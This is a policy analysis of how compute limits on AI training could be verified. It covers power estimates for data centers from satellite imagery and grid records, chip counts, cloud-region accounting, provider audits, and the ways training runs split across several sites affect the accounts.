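Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures large AI sites, mostly from public evidence. The group looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image. The most useful is the cooling equipment, which usually stands around the buildings or on the roof because the chips produce so much heat. The other two are rows of backup diesel generators beside the buildings and a nearby substation. In China a rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables leaving it are still visible.

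Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when a developer clears the land and roofs the buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes much sharper commercial images, with 30 cm or less per pixel.

Permits add details that images can't provide. In the United States, an operator normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can indicate the site's peak demand. However, Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than this. Permit applications for gas turbines may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the planned number of buildings.

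Utility filings show the demand developers expect, which may never materialise. Developers sometimes ask for power at several places and build at only one. In a June 2026 order, US energy regulators raised concerns about speculative and duplicate requests. Transmission companies told the regulators that many data centers start with far less demand than they eventually reach. A verifier should therefore treat a filing as a reason to look at a site, and use images or meter readings to find out what is there.

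The public record has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and many local governments publish no permits online. Some large buildings also lack the usual outward signs of a data center. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

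### From cooling fans to megawatts

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it estimates power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit with a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number and diameter of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Applying standard conversions to the towers' water flow, as stated in a permit, gives about 212 MW.

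If the type and number of chips are known, Epoch AI uses a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14.

The factor of 1.14 covers other computing equipment, such as the network. To estimate total facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which covers cooling and other overheads. It assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

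The cooling model isn't always as accurate as it was in Omaha. Judging by product specifications, real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on those same comparisons. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

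Combining sources helps in estimating a campus's power. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In general, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks three sites highest as of November. The last column applies the factor of 1.4 in both directions.

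| Site | Estimated IT power | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the true order could be different. The ranking also reflects how much power each site can draw, which may be more than it uses. Microsoft's Wisconsin site is the largest planned, at 2,263 MW by 2028.

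A treaty body would need a method that both sides could repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse its satellite images. SemiAnalysis, a research company with a similar model, sells its results and keeps the model private.

### How grid rules define a site

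An agreement would also have to define where a campus ends. Electricity regulators face a similar problem, because a developer could split one site into several small connections to avoid a rule for large customers. American rules deal with this by adding up demand at a site.

Texas has the clearest law. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires standards for connecting any single site with total demand above 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the state's utility commission voted to publish draft standards on 12 March 2026.

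The federal rules are less settled. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider rules for customers above about 20 MW (FERC, *Docket No. RM26-4-000*). FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders to six regional grid operators. In its order to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and on the East Coast, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at "a single site behind one or more points of interconnection", with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026).

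That definition is only a suggestion, because the order asked PJM either to defend its existing rules or to propose new ones. On 16 November PJM proposed a threshold of 50 MW at a single location and asked FERC to decide within 120 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. All six operators have now proposed rules, but Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that they differ by region and don't form a national standard. On 12 October PJM was also due to start a registry in which utilities must report large customers at a single site (Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

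The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, is working on a definition specifically for data centers. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) ordered it to file standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarised the August draft for the Texas grid operator. The draft defined a computational load site as one or more buildings, structures or installations that mainly contain computing equipment and get power from the bulk grid. Owners would have to register a site of 50 MW or more if it connects at 100 kV or above, regardless of how many connection points it uses.

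The standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC then submitted its proposals to FERC in November. The proposals need FERC's approval to become binding.

These definitions are a useful starting point for an agreement because they combine several buildings and feeds into one site. NERC's draft also distinguishes a site's owner from its operator and gives duties to both, which would help where a landlord controls the property and a tenant runs the chips.

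An agreement would still have to define what counts as one location. A version of NERC's definition presented by Texas RE, the body that oversees reliability standards in Texas, requires the buildings to be "at a single location", but that phrase sets no maximum distance. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that have the same hardware owner or facility operator, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Meta's Prometheus, which has owned and leased buildings spread over several kilometres, could be one site under Epoch AI's definition and several under a grid rule. For accounting, the fibre between the buildings matters more than distance or power lines, because it determines whether the buildings can work as one cluster.

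The grid thresholds are also too high for an agreement about training. Suppose a site stays just below NERC's limit at 49 MW and needs a fifth as much power for cooling as for computing. It could run about 29,000 chips of 1.4 kW each, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 100 days at 40% utilization.

Even so, grid records could give a verifier a second source to check against. Under the draft that Meier describes, owners would tell grid planners how much of a site consists of computing equipment and how they expect it to be used. They would update this information at least every 13 months, or sooner after certain changes. Thirteen months is a long time for an AI campus. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in less than six months, between September 2024 and February 2025.

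### From megawatts to chips

In its simplest form, the conversion is a single division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip.

Dividing the reference campus's 140 MW of IT power by 1.4 kW per chip gives 100,000 chips. If the verifier knows the IT power only to within 5%, the uncertainty is 7 MW, or 5,000 chips. The operator diverted that many chips to the warehouse in the earlier example.

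The same percentage matters more at a larger site. At Colossus 2, 5% of 946 MW is about 47 MW, enough to run about 34,000 H100-equivalents at 1.4 kW each. Those could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than three months. The site's chips are probably more efficient than the H100, in which case 47 MW would support even more compute.

Satellite estimates are far less precise than this. With an error factor of 1.4, an estimate of 140 MW could mean anything from 100 to 196 MW, or about 71,000 to 140,000 chips. A verifier would need meters to get within 5%. On the reference campus, a billing meter accurate to half a per cent would add an error of only about 500 chips. The larger errors come from working out how much of the electricity reached the chips and what kind of chips they were.

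Suppose the meter at the grid connection reads a steady 168 MW, every chip is running at full power, and the verifier doesn't know the site's overhead or its chips. The table shows four possible interpretations.

| Total power ÷ IT power | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | H100s | 140 MW | 100,000 |
| 1.09 | H100s | 154 MW | 110,000 |
| 1.4 | H100s | 120 MW | 86,000 |
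| 1.2 | Nvidia Rubin GPUs | 140 MW | 224,000 |

The ratio of 1.09 is Google's average across its data centers in 2025, while 1.4 is Epoch AI's default for the peak at smaller companies. Using one instead of the other changes the estimate by 24,000 chips. The ratio also changes with the weather, so a verifier who used a winter ratio in summer would count some of the extra cooling power as computing power.

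Chip generation makes the biggest difference. Nvidia's figures imply that each Rubin GPU needs about 2.5 kW and has the 16-bit computing capacity of four H100s. An operator could therefore more than double the reference campus's computing capacity by replacing its chips, with no increase in power and little visible change outside. To detect the swap, inspectors would need to see the delivery at the gate or check the racks.

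Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from estimates of which chips each company owned when a site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it would assume a mix of the company's two most recent TPU generations. It also compares chips by their 8-bit performance, because it believes most frontier training runs use an 8-bit format. An agreement based on 16-bit performance would give different totals for the same site.

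### Electricity that the grid meter misses

Some campuses generate their own power. Satellite images of the Abilene campus show gas turbines as well as a substation. If the reference campus took 60 MW from turbines and the rest from the grid, a verifier who read only the grid meter would miss more than a third of the campus's demand.

The grid meter could be even more misleading at a campus next to a power plant. Suppose the plant produces 200 MW, the campus uses 168 MW and the other 32 MW goes to the grid through a shared connection. The meter would record only the 32 MW export, so the site would look like a small power station rather than a large customer. FERC's suggested definition of a large load excludes such arrangements because the commission is dealing with them separately. Texas also has a separate rule, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205*, for large customers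 that share a site with existing generation. A compute agreement would have to cover both kinds of site and require meters on the generators as well as the grid connection.

Inspectors can partly check for hidden generation by tracking fuel deliveries. Running 5,000 extra chips on diesel would take about 5,000 MWh a month. If a generator produces 4 kWh per litre, that requires more than 1.2 million litres of diesel, or over 40 tanker lorries. Gas delivered by pipeline is harder to notice, but inspectors can meter it.

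Batteries make a campus's hourly meter readings hard to interpret, but they have little effect on the monthly total because they have to recharge. They can change when the campus draws electricity, and they waste some of it, but they can't generate any. To run 5,000 chips for a day without using the grid, an operator would need 168 MWh of stored energy, and recharging the batteries would later show up on the meter as extra demand.

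Grid demand can also drop sharply within moments. According to Meier, data centers in the area served by the utility Dominion cut their demand by about 3.8 GW on 22 July 2026, after a fault that the grid had cleared normally. That is more than 20 times the total demand of the reference campus. Data centers have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through such events, so a drop in demand at the grid meter doesn't prove that computing has stopped.

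Finally, a verifier has to find every feed. If the reference campus received its 168 MW through three equal connections and the verifier knew about only two, the third could supply about 33,000 uncounted chips. A shared substation leads to an overcount, because its total includes the neighbours' power. This could easily happen in New Albany, where Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park while looking for part of Prometheus.

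### How much power can reveal about use

As with a single building, power evidence is most convincing for a campus that is supposed to be switched off, provided inspectors have found every source of electricity. It can also test a claim that a new campus hasn't started operating.

A verifier can use a working campus's power to set an upper limit on its computing by assuming the most efficient chips available. For the reference campus, that means using the Rubin figure of 224,000 H100-equivalents, even if the operator declares 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, the site could deliver up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP a month, more than twice what the declared chips could deliver. On the same assumptions, its IT power would have to stay below about 5 MW to rule out a 10^26 FLOP run lasting a year. That power limit would be lower if the developer trained in a 4-bit format.

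Below that limit, the amount of power doesn't show what kind of work the chips are doing. A large training run may produce a recognizable pattern because thousands of chips tend to pause together while they exchange results, which makes demand rise and fall within seconds. The draft NERC standards would require recorders at a site's main transformers to capture grid disturbances, and a verifier might be able to use similar equipment to look for this pattern. But batteries can smooth it out, and other jobs on the campus can obscure it.

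The power supply also doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, but it often can't tell who rents a site or how much of it they use, because cloud companies keep many of these arrangements secret.

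## Can a cloud region or availability zone be an accounting unit?

A cloud region is a poor unit for counting chips but useful for recording who used them. The provider knows which customers rent its machines and for how long, which someone watching a campus from outside usually can't find out. But a region has no physical perimeter. It is a name the provider gives to a set of sites, and the provider can change the set without moving any hardware. An availability zone covers a smaller area but has the same weakness.

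### What providers mean by a region

Customers choose a region mainly to keep their work close to their users or inside a particular country. They spread it over several zones so that a power failure in one doesn't stop all of it. Providers can serve both purposes without saying which building a customer's machines are in. The big American providers also define regions and zones differently from one another.

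Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the most physical definition. Its *Regions and Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with independent power, cooling and physical security, and a region as a group of at least three zones. The zones in a region are many kilometres apart but all within 100 km of each other, so a region could cover nearly 8,000 square kilometres.

Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* describes regions and zones as "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources". A Google region normally has at least three zones in at least three data centers, but in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal the three zones share one or two data centers. So a Google zone can be smaller than a building, whereas an AWS zone can be larger than one. Google also leases some of its data centers, so part of a region may be in a building that another company controls.

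Google's largest concentrations of AI chips can be a long way from the rest of their region. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists a zone in Austin that belongs to the Dallas region, about 300 km away, and another in Lincoln, Nebraska, that belongs to a region in Council Bluffs, Iowa. According to Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones*, such zones are typically "within a 5ms radius" of the ordinary ones. Light in fibre travels 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds, so that radius could be as much as 1,000 km, or 500 km if the figure is for a round trip. Customers can use it to estimate how responsive a service will be, but it is too large for an inspector to locate the site.

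On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, each data center belongs to a physical zone. Customers see logical zones, which Microsoft matches to physical zones separately for each subscription. If a customer doesn't choose a zone, Azure may put the work in any of them.

### One zone name, several places

The same zone name can refer to different places for different customers. Azure matches zone names to physical zones when a customer opens a subscription. Oracle, which offers a database service on Azure, gives an example from the East US region in which zone 1 is the physical zone eastus-az1 for one subscription and eastus-az3 for another.

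For years, AWS did something similar in its oldest regions. It mapped zone letters to physical locations separately for each account created before November 2025, so one customer's us-east-1a may not be another's. This helps spread the load, since many customers would otherwise choose the zone ending in "a". Newer accounts all get the same mapping.

Suppose two AWS customers each tell a verifier that they rent 10,000 chips in us-east-1a. The verifier might look for 20,000 chips in one place and find 10,000, although both customers told the truth. The verifier could also make the opposite error if two customers name different zones but their chips are in the same building.

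Fixed identifiers solve this part of the problem. Each AWS zone also has an ID, such as use1-az1, that refers to the same place in every account. Customers can use the ID when they request machines, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several EC2 APIs* (2025). Microsoft's physical zone names could serve the same purpose. A verifier should get the list of zones from the provider rather than a customer, because customers don't all see the same zones. For example, AWS's Northern California region has three zones, but newer accounts can use only two.

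### A boundary the provider can redraw

A zone's contents can change even if its ID stays the same. AWS can add a data center to a zone or a zone to a region, and it has announced a Maryland zone for its Virginia region. If a provider reassigned a campus with 10,000 chips from one region to another, the accounts would record a transfer of 10,000 chips even though none had moved.

The parties could prevent this by defining each region as a dated list of buildings with addresses. The provider would have to report any change to the list as a boundary change, separately from deliveries and removals. Google says its certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, contains the full list of its cloud data center locations, so such lists already exist. AWS publishes only the state or country of each zone, and might want to give inspectors the addresses in confidence.

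With a list like this, a region's account is the sum of its building or campus accounts. Nuclear inspectors can similarly merge several areas into one for their own accounts. The region's total is then as accurate as the counts at each site, because inspectors still have to watch gates and read serial numbers there.

### How a scheduler moves a job

A scheduler is software that assigns jobs to machines. Each job request specifies the number and type of chips needed. The scheduler finds free machines, starts the job and restarts it if something fails. If more urgent work needs the same chips, the scheduler can save a checkpoint, pause the job and resume it later on other machines.

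Before maintenance on a machine, Google Cloud can move a running virtual machine (a software-defined computer that a customer rents) to other hardware in the same zone while it stays online, so the customer may not notice. Some types of virtual machine don't support this and have to stop and restart elsewhere. In both cases, the customer's records give the same zone as before. If the zone includes several buildings, only the provider's internal logs can show which building the work ran in.

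Customers can also let Google pick a zone with free capacity, but many of its tools require customers to select AI zones explicitly. This helps with accounting because the request then includes the location.

Engineers at Meta submit training jobs without naming a region, and MAST, a scheduler that the company described in 2024, assigns each job and its data to a region. For a company with such a system, moving work to another region is a routine way to use spare chips, so a verifier can't treat every move as suspicious.

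Moving a training run between regions doesn't take long compared with the run itself. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and a 14 TB checkpoint, which includes the extra values needed to resume training. The training data is 60 TB of text, and the link between regions carries 100 gigabits per second.

| Part of the job | What happens to it | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Copied to the second region | Seconds |
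| Checkpoint, 14 TB | Copied to the second region | About 19 minutes |
| Training data, 60 TB | Copied, unless the second region already has it | About 80 minutes |
| Chips | Stay in the first region | None |
| Chip-hours already used | Stay in the first region's account | None |

Inference can move even faster. If two regions both hold a copy of the model, the provider only has to redirect users' requests from one to the other, and this frees the first region's chips within seconds.

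### What migration does to the accounts

When a job migrates between regions, no chips move, so an inspector who counted both sites before and after would find the same serial numbers in the same racks. The stock account is still correct, but it can't show where a training run took place.

The chip-hour accounts do change, and they can be misleading if the verifier reads them one region at a time. Suppose the reference campus does half of a 10^26 FLOP run, and an identical campus in another region finishes it. Each region's account records about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agreement limited each region to less than 10^26 FLOP, the run would pass despite reaching the forbidden size. The limit has to apply to the whole run, and the records have to cover the run in every region it uses.

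A dishonest operator can also count the same work twice when a job moves. Say a job runs for ten days on 20,000 chips in the first region, using 4.8 million chip-hours, and then moves. If the operator reports those ten days again in the second region, it can hide 4.8 million chip-hours of secret work there, enough for about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization.

The remedy is similar to matching the records from both ends of a chip shipment. The first region's account lists the last checkpoint produced there, and the second region's account lists the checkpoint that training started from. If the two match, the verifier can join the accounts, and if the same training steps appear in both, the verifier can see the overlap. This requires access to both accounts, so it doesn't work if one region is outside the agreement.

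Inference makes regional accounts noisier because, when a provider sends requests wherever chips are free, the same region may be busy one hour and quiet the next. The verifier can't assume that a region's missing inference work went elsewhere. The provider has to show that another region received the extra requests or prove that the first region's chips were idle.

### Accounts by customer

A provider's records are more useful for working out who used the compute. Its allocation logs show which customer had which machines, and its bills have to be accurate because customers check them.

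*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal to use these records. According to the summary in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), it suggests that companies operating data centers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers by keeping records of compute use, verifying developers' commitments about it, and enforcing rules. Enforcement could be quick, since a provider can cut off a customer's access remotely.

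*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald, describes a procedure for using these records, called a compute provisioning audit. The provider first collects each customer's allocation logs and billing records, along with utilization or power measurements if it has them. It then estimates each customer's compute with the earlier formula, which multiplies peak speed, utilization, active seconds and number of chips.

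For a customer who uses 20,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization, this gives

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 20,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the provider can't measure utilization, it can use a default value or estimate the work from power readings. It adds up each customer's jobs, compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed, and reports to the regulator or an accredited auditor twice a year.

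Comparing the logs with billed hours can expose missing jobs. In the example, the customer's bill should show 14.4 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs add up to only 12 million, the customer may have left the other 2.4 million reserved chip-hours idle, or the provider may have left out a job of up to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

But the comparison can't detect chip-hours that the provider never billed. Suppose the reference campus bills 60 million of its 72 million chip-hours in a month, and the jobs also add up to 60 million. The totals match, yet the other 12 million chip-hours could have delivered 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Some providers, including Google, also train their own models, and that work may never appear on a customer's bill. Full compute accounting would reveal the unbilled hours because it starts from the stock of chips rather than the bills.

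Twice-yearly reports are also a slow way to catch a large run. A customer with the whole reference campus could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, five months before the next report. The paper rates the audit's effectiveness as medium and describes it as relatively invasive. It suggests limiting the audit to customers above a certain level of use in high-risk countries.

Avellar and Grunewald designed the audit for possible future limits on how much compute foreign providers could sell to certain customers. The November 2026 US rule on remote use has since made such counts more relevant.

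### Who counts as one customer?

A billing account isn't the same as a company. At Google Cloud, several projects can share one billing account, and a company can open more accounts through its subsidiaries. A customer may also be a smaller cloud company that rents the chips to others, in which case the provider knows the reseller but may not know the user.

Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter identity checks for high-risk chip sales, covering parent companies, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control a company) and large shareholders. They think cloud providers could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business. Unusually high compute use by a biology laboratory, for example, would be a reason to ask questions. A well-funded adversary could evade this comparison by buying a company whose ordinary business needs a lot of compute.

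Even if every provider keeps honest records, a customer could avoid being reported by splitting a training run among several of them. Suppose providers report any customer who uses more than 5 million chip-hours in a quarter. A 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilization takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a customer could split it between 14 providers and stay just below the threshold at each. Using 10,000 chips at a time, the customer could train for about three weeks at one provider, move the checkpoint to the next, and finish in under ten months. This wouldn't require connecting the providers' sites, so it is a separate problem from one run using several sites at once.

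Avellar and Grunewald therefore think that providers would need a way to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. A regulator could instead collect the reports and add them up itself, so that providers wouldn't learn about each other's customers. Either arrangement needs a common identifier for each company and its subsidiaries. The reporting threshold would also have to be low enough that each provider reports its part of a company's use.

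### A region's name and the law

A region's name doesn't reliably show which country's law applies. AWS extends its regions with small sites called Local Zones, which bring services closer to users. It lists them in 35 metropolitan areas, 18 of them outside the United States. According to AWS, the Local Zone in Buenos Aires has the code us-east-1-bue-1a because it belongs to the region in Virginia. A compute total for us-east-1 could therefore include machines in Argentina. The amount of AI compute there is probably small, but the same naming system could cover a much larger site.

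AWS also installs its own equipment in customers' buildings, under a service called Outposts. Customers manage it with the same software tools they use for other AWS machines. Inspectors would need permission from whoever controls the building, even if AWS had agreed to inspections everywhere else.

Richardson and colleagues explain two grounds on which a government can claim authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle, the country where the building stands has jurisdiction. Under the nationality principle, a government can also regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. In practice, a government has control only if it can enforce its claim and the company cooperates.

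The two principles often point to different governments. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Richardson and colleagues call these initial estimates. The data ends in 2024 and includes planned projects, and investment stands in for computing capacity. Projects worth 36% of total investment had no identified operator.

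The host country matters most for the chip account, because inspectors need its permission to enter. The operator's home country may be better placed to obtain the usage records. If an American company runs a data center in Malaysia, a US-China agreement could exclude the site because it is outside both countries, or include it because the operator is American. The parties would have to settle this in advance and record the building's country and the operator's nationality separately. Otherwise an operator could leave a region's foreign sites out of the chip account while still using them for its customers' work.

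## What happens to the accounts when one training run uses several sites?

When one training run uses several sites, each site's accounts can be correct without showing how large the run is. To find the total, a verifier needs a record that covers the run at every site. Network traffic is a poor source for that record because its volume depends on the model's size and how often the sites exchange results, and only slightly on how much computing the chips do between exchanges.

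When one training run uses several sites, they work at the same time and have to keep combining their results, whereas a job that migrates runs at only one site at a time. Developers can synchronise the sites at every training step or only occasionally, or they can use some sites just to generate training samples.

### Synchronising at every step

The first method extends what already happens between the buildings of a campus.

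1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The developer splits a batch of training data between the sites according to their computing capacity.
3. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, which is a list of how much to change each weight.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every site applies the same average to its copy, and the next step begins.

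The chips may have to wait during the exchange, so the sites need very fast links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the speed needed for a hypothetical 10 GW run at 23 sites near American gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each step takes about 5 seconds of computing. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the run takes at most 5% longer than at a single site. Light covers the distance in only 24 milliseconds, but sending the gradient takes much longer because it is 144 TB at two bytes per weight. The links would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

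Google trained Gemini Ultra on pods in multiple data centers, splitting the model within each pod and the data between pods, according to its technical report *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with several pods of 8,960 chips. The sites may not have been far apart, since Epoch AI describes the data centers used for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model across multiple data centers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested multi-site training that May on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

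Microsoft has built a permanent network for training runs that use several sites. Dedicated fibre connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", but the article doesn't name a model that the two sites trained together. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the same article that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. OpenAI says it trains frontier models both at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, but this doesn't establish that any single run used both.

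These disclosures show that companies can train one model at several sites. They don't give each site's share of the work, which the accounts would need.

### Synchronising less often

The second method reduces the number of exchanges. Its best-known version is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. The sites again start with identical weights, but each trains on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. At the end of the round, the sites average the changes in their weights, use the average to update the shared model, and start again.

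If M sites begin a round with weights θ_old and site m ends it with θ_m, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

In the simplest version, the new shared weights are

θ_new = θ_old − α × Δ,

where α sets the size of the update. DiLoCo itself adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. If a round lasts 100 steps, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training.

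Google has since removed the need for all sites to finish a round together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step, in the background. A central program collects the fragment from whichever groups of chips are ready and sends back an updated version. If one group fails, the others keep going. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight separate groups spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue without failed hardware. A developer might therefore use the method for reliability, even if it had plenty of bandwidth and was not trying to hide anything.

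The table shows the main published runs that used low-communication methods between separate participants. The American company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Bandwidth | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to about 14, with eight H100s each | Ordinary internet links | Computing 82.1% of the time |
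| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, with at least eight Nvidia B200s each | 110 Mbit/s up, 500 Mbit/s down | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google's test | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds combining their results. They sent only the largest changes, each stored in two bits, which made the data more than 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data center, though Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

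Besides adding waiting time, splitting a run across sites may reduce how much the model improves with each training step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this to the way DiLoCo combines the sites' work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single site. Google's newer results are better, with *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reporting average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training. But the paper compares the two only on models with up to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples.

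### Generating samples at other sites

The third method suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it to favour the approaches that worked. Generating the attempts is inference, so it can happen at a different site from the training.

1. The training site sends the current weights to the sampling sites.
2. The sampling sites run the model on a set of problems and collect its answers.
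3. A program scores the answers, and the sampling sites return them.
4. The training site adjusts the weights and sends out a new version.

The sampling sites don't need to wait for each new version of the weights. According to Epoch AI, they often use weights two to five steps old, so they can generate answers while newer weights are still arriving. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, and coordinated more than 800 machines. Sampling used four times as much compute as training.

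Suppose a reinforcement learning run with the same split uses 10^26 FLOP in total. The training site's account would show 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and the other 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be recorded elsewhere as inference. Even if every entry were accurate, a verifier who added up only the entries labelled "training" would count only a fifth of the run's compute. To cover the whole run, an agreement would have to specify that generating samples for training counts towards the limit.

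Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company's network lets it allocate pre-training, reinforcement learning and the generation of artificial training data across its sites as needed.

### How much data would cross the boundary?

The trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a 100 Gbit/s link takes

16 × 10^12 ÷ 10^11 = 160 seconds.

If two sites synchronise every ten seconds, each must send an average of 1.6 Tbit/s. If they synchronise once an hour, the average falls to 4.4 Gbit/s. Compression can reduce it much further. The table gives the average rate in each direction.

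| What each site sends | Size | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full update every ten seconds | 2 TB | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Full update every hour | 2 TB | 4.4 Gbit/s |
| Hourly update at four bits per weight | 0.5 TB | 1.1 Gbit/s |
| Hourly update with Covenant-72B's compression | 27 GB | 61 Mbit/s |

The last rate is about Epoch AI's figure for a typical home internet upload speed. Nobody has shown that a trillion-weight model can train well with so much compression, but if one can, a boundary monitor might have to detect a data flow this small.

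In reinforcement learning, the training site sends more data to the sampling sites than it receives from them. If the sampling sites receive new weights every hour, the training site sends each of them an average of 4.4 Gbit/s. The answers they return are text, which takes up much less space. If 20,000 chips each generate 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and each token takes four bytes, the return traffic is only 0.64 Gbit/s. This traffic would look much like the output of an ordinary chatbot service.

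### Why traffic is a weaker record than a weighed shipment

When a nuclear plant ships a cylinder of uranium, the sender and receiver can both weigh it. The weight and a measurement of the composition together give the quantity of uranium that moved, and the sender no longer has it. But when a site sends model data, it keeps a copy, and the size of the file doesn't show how much computing went into it.

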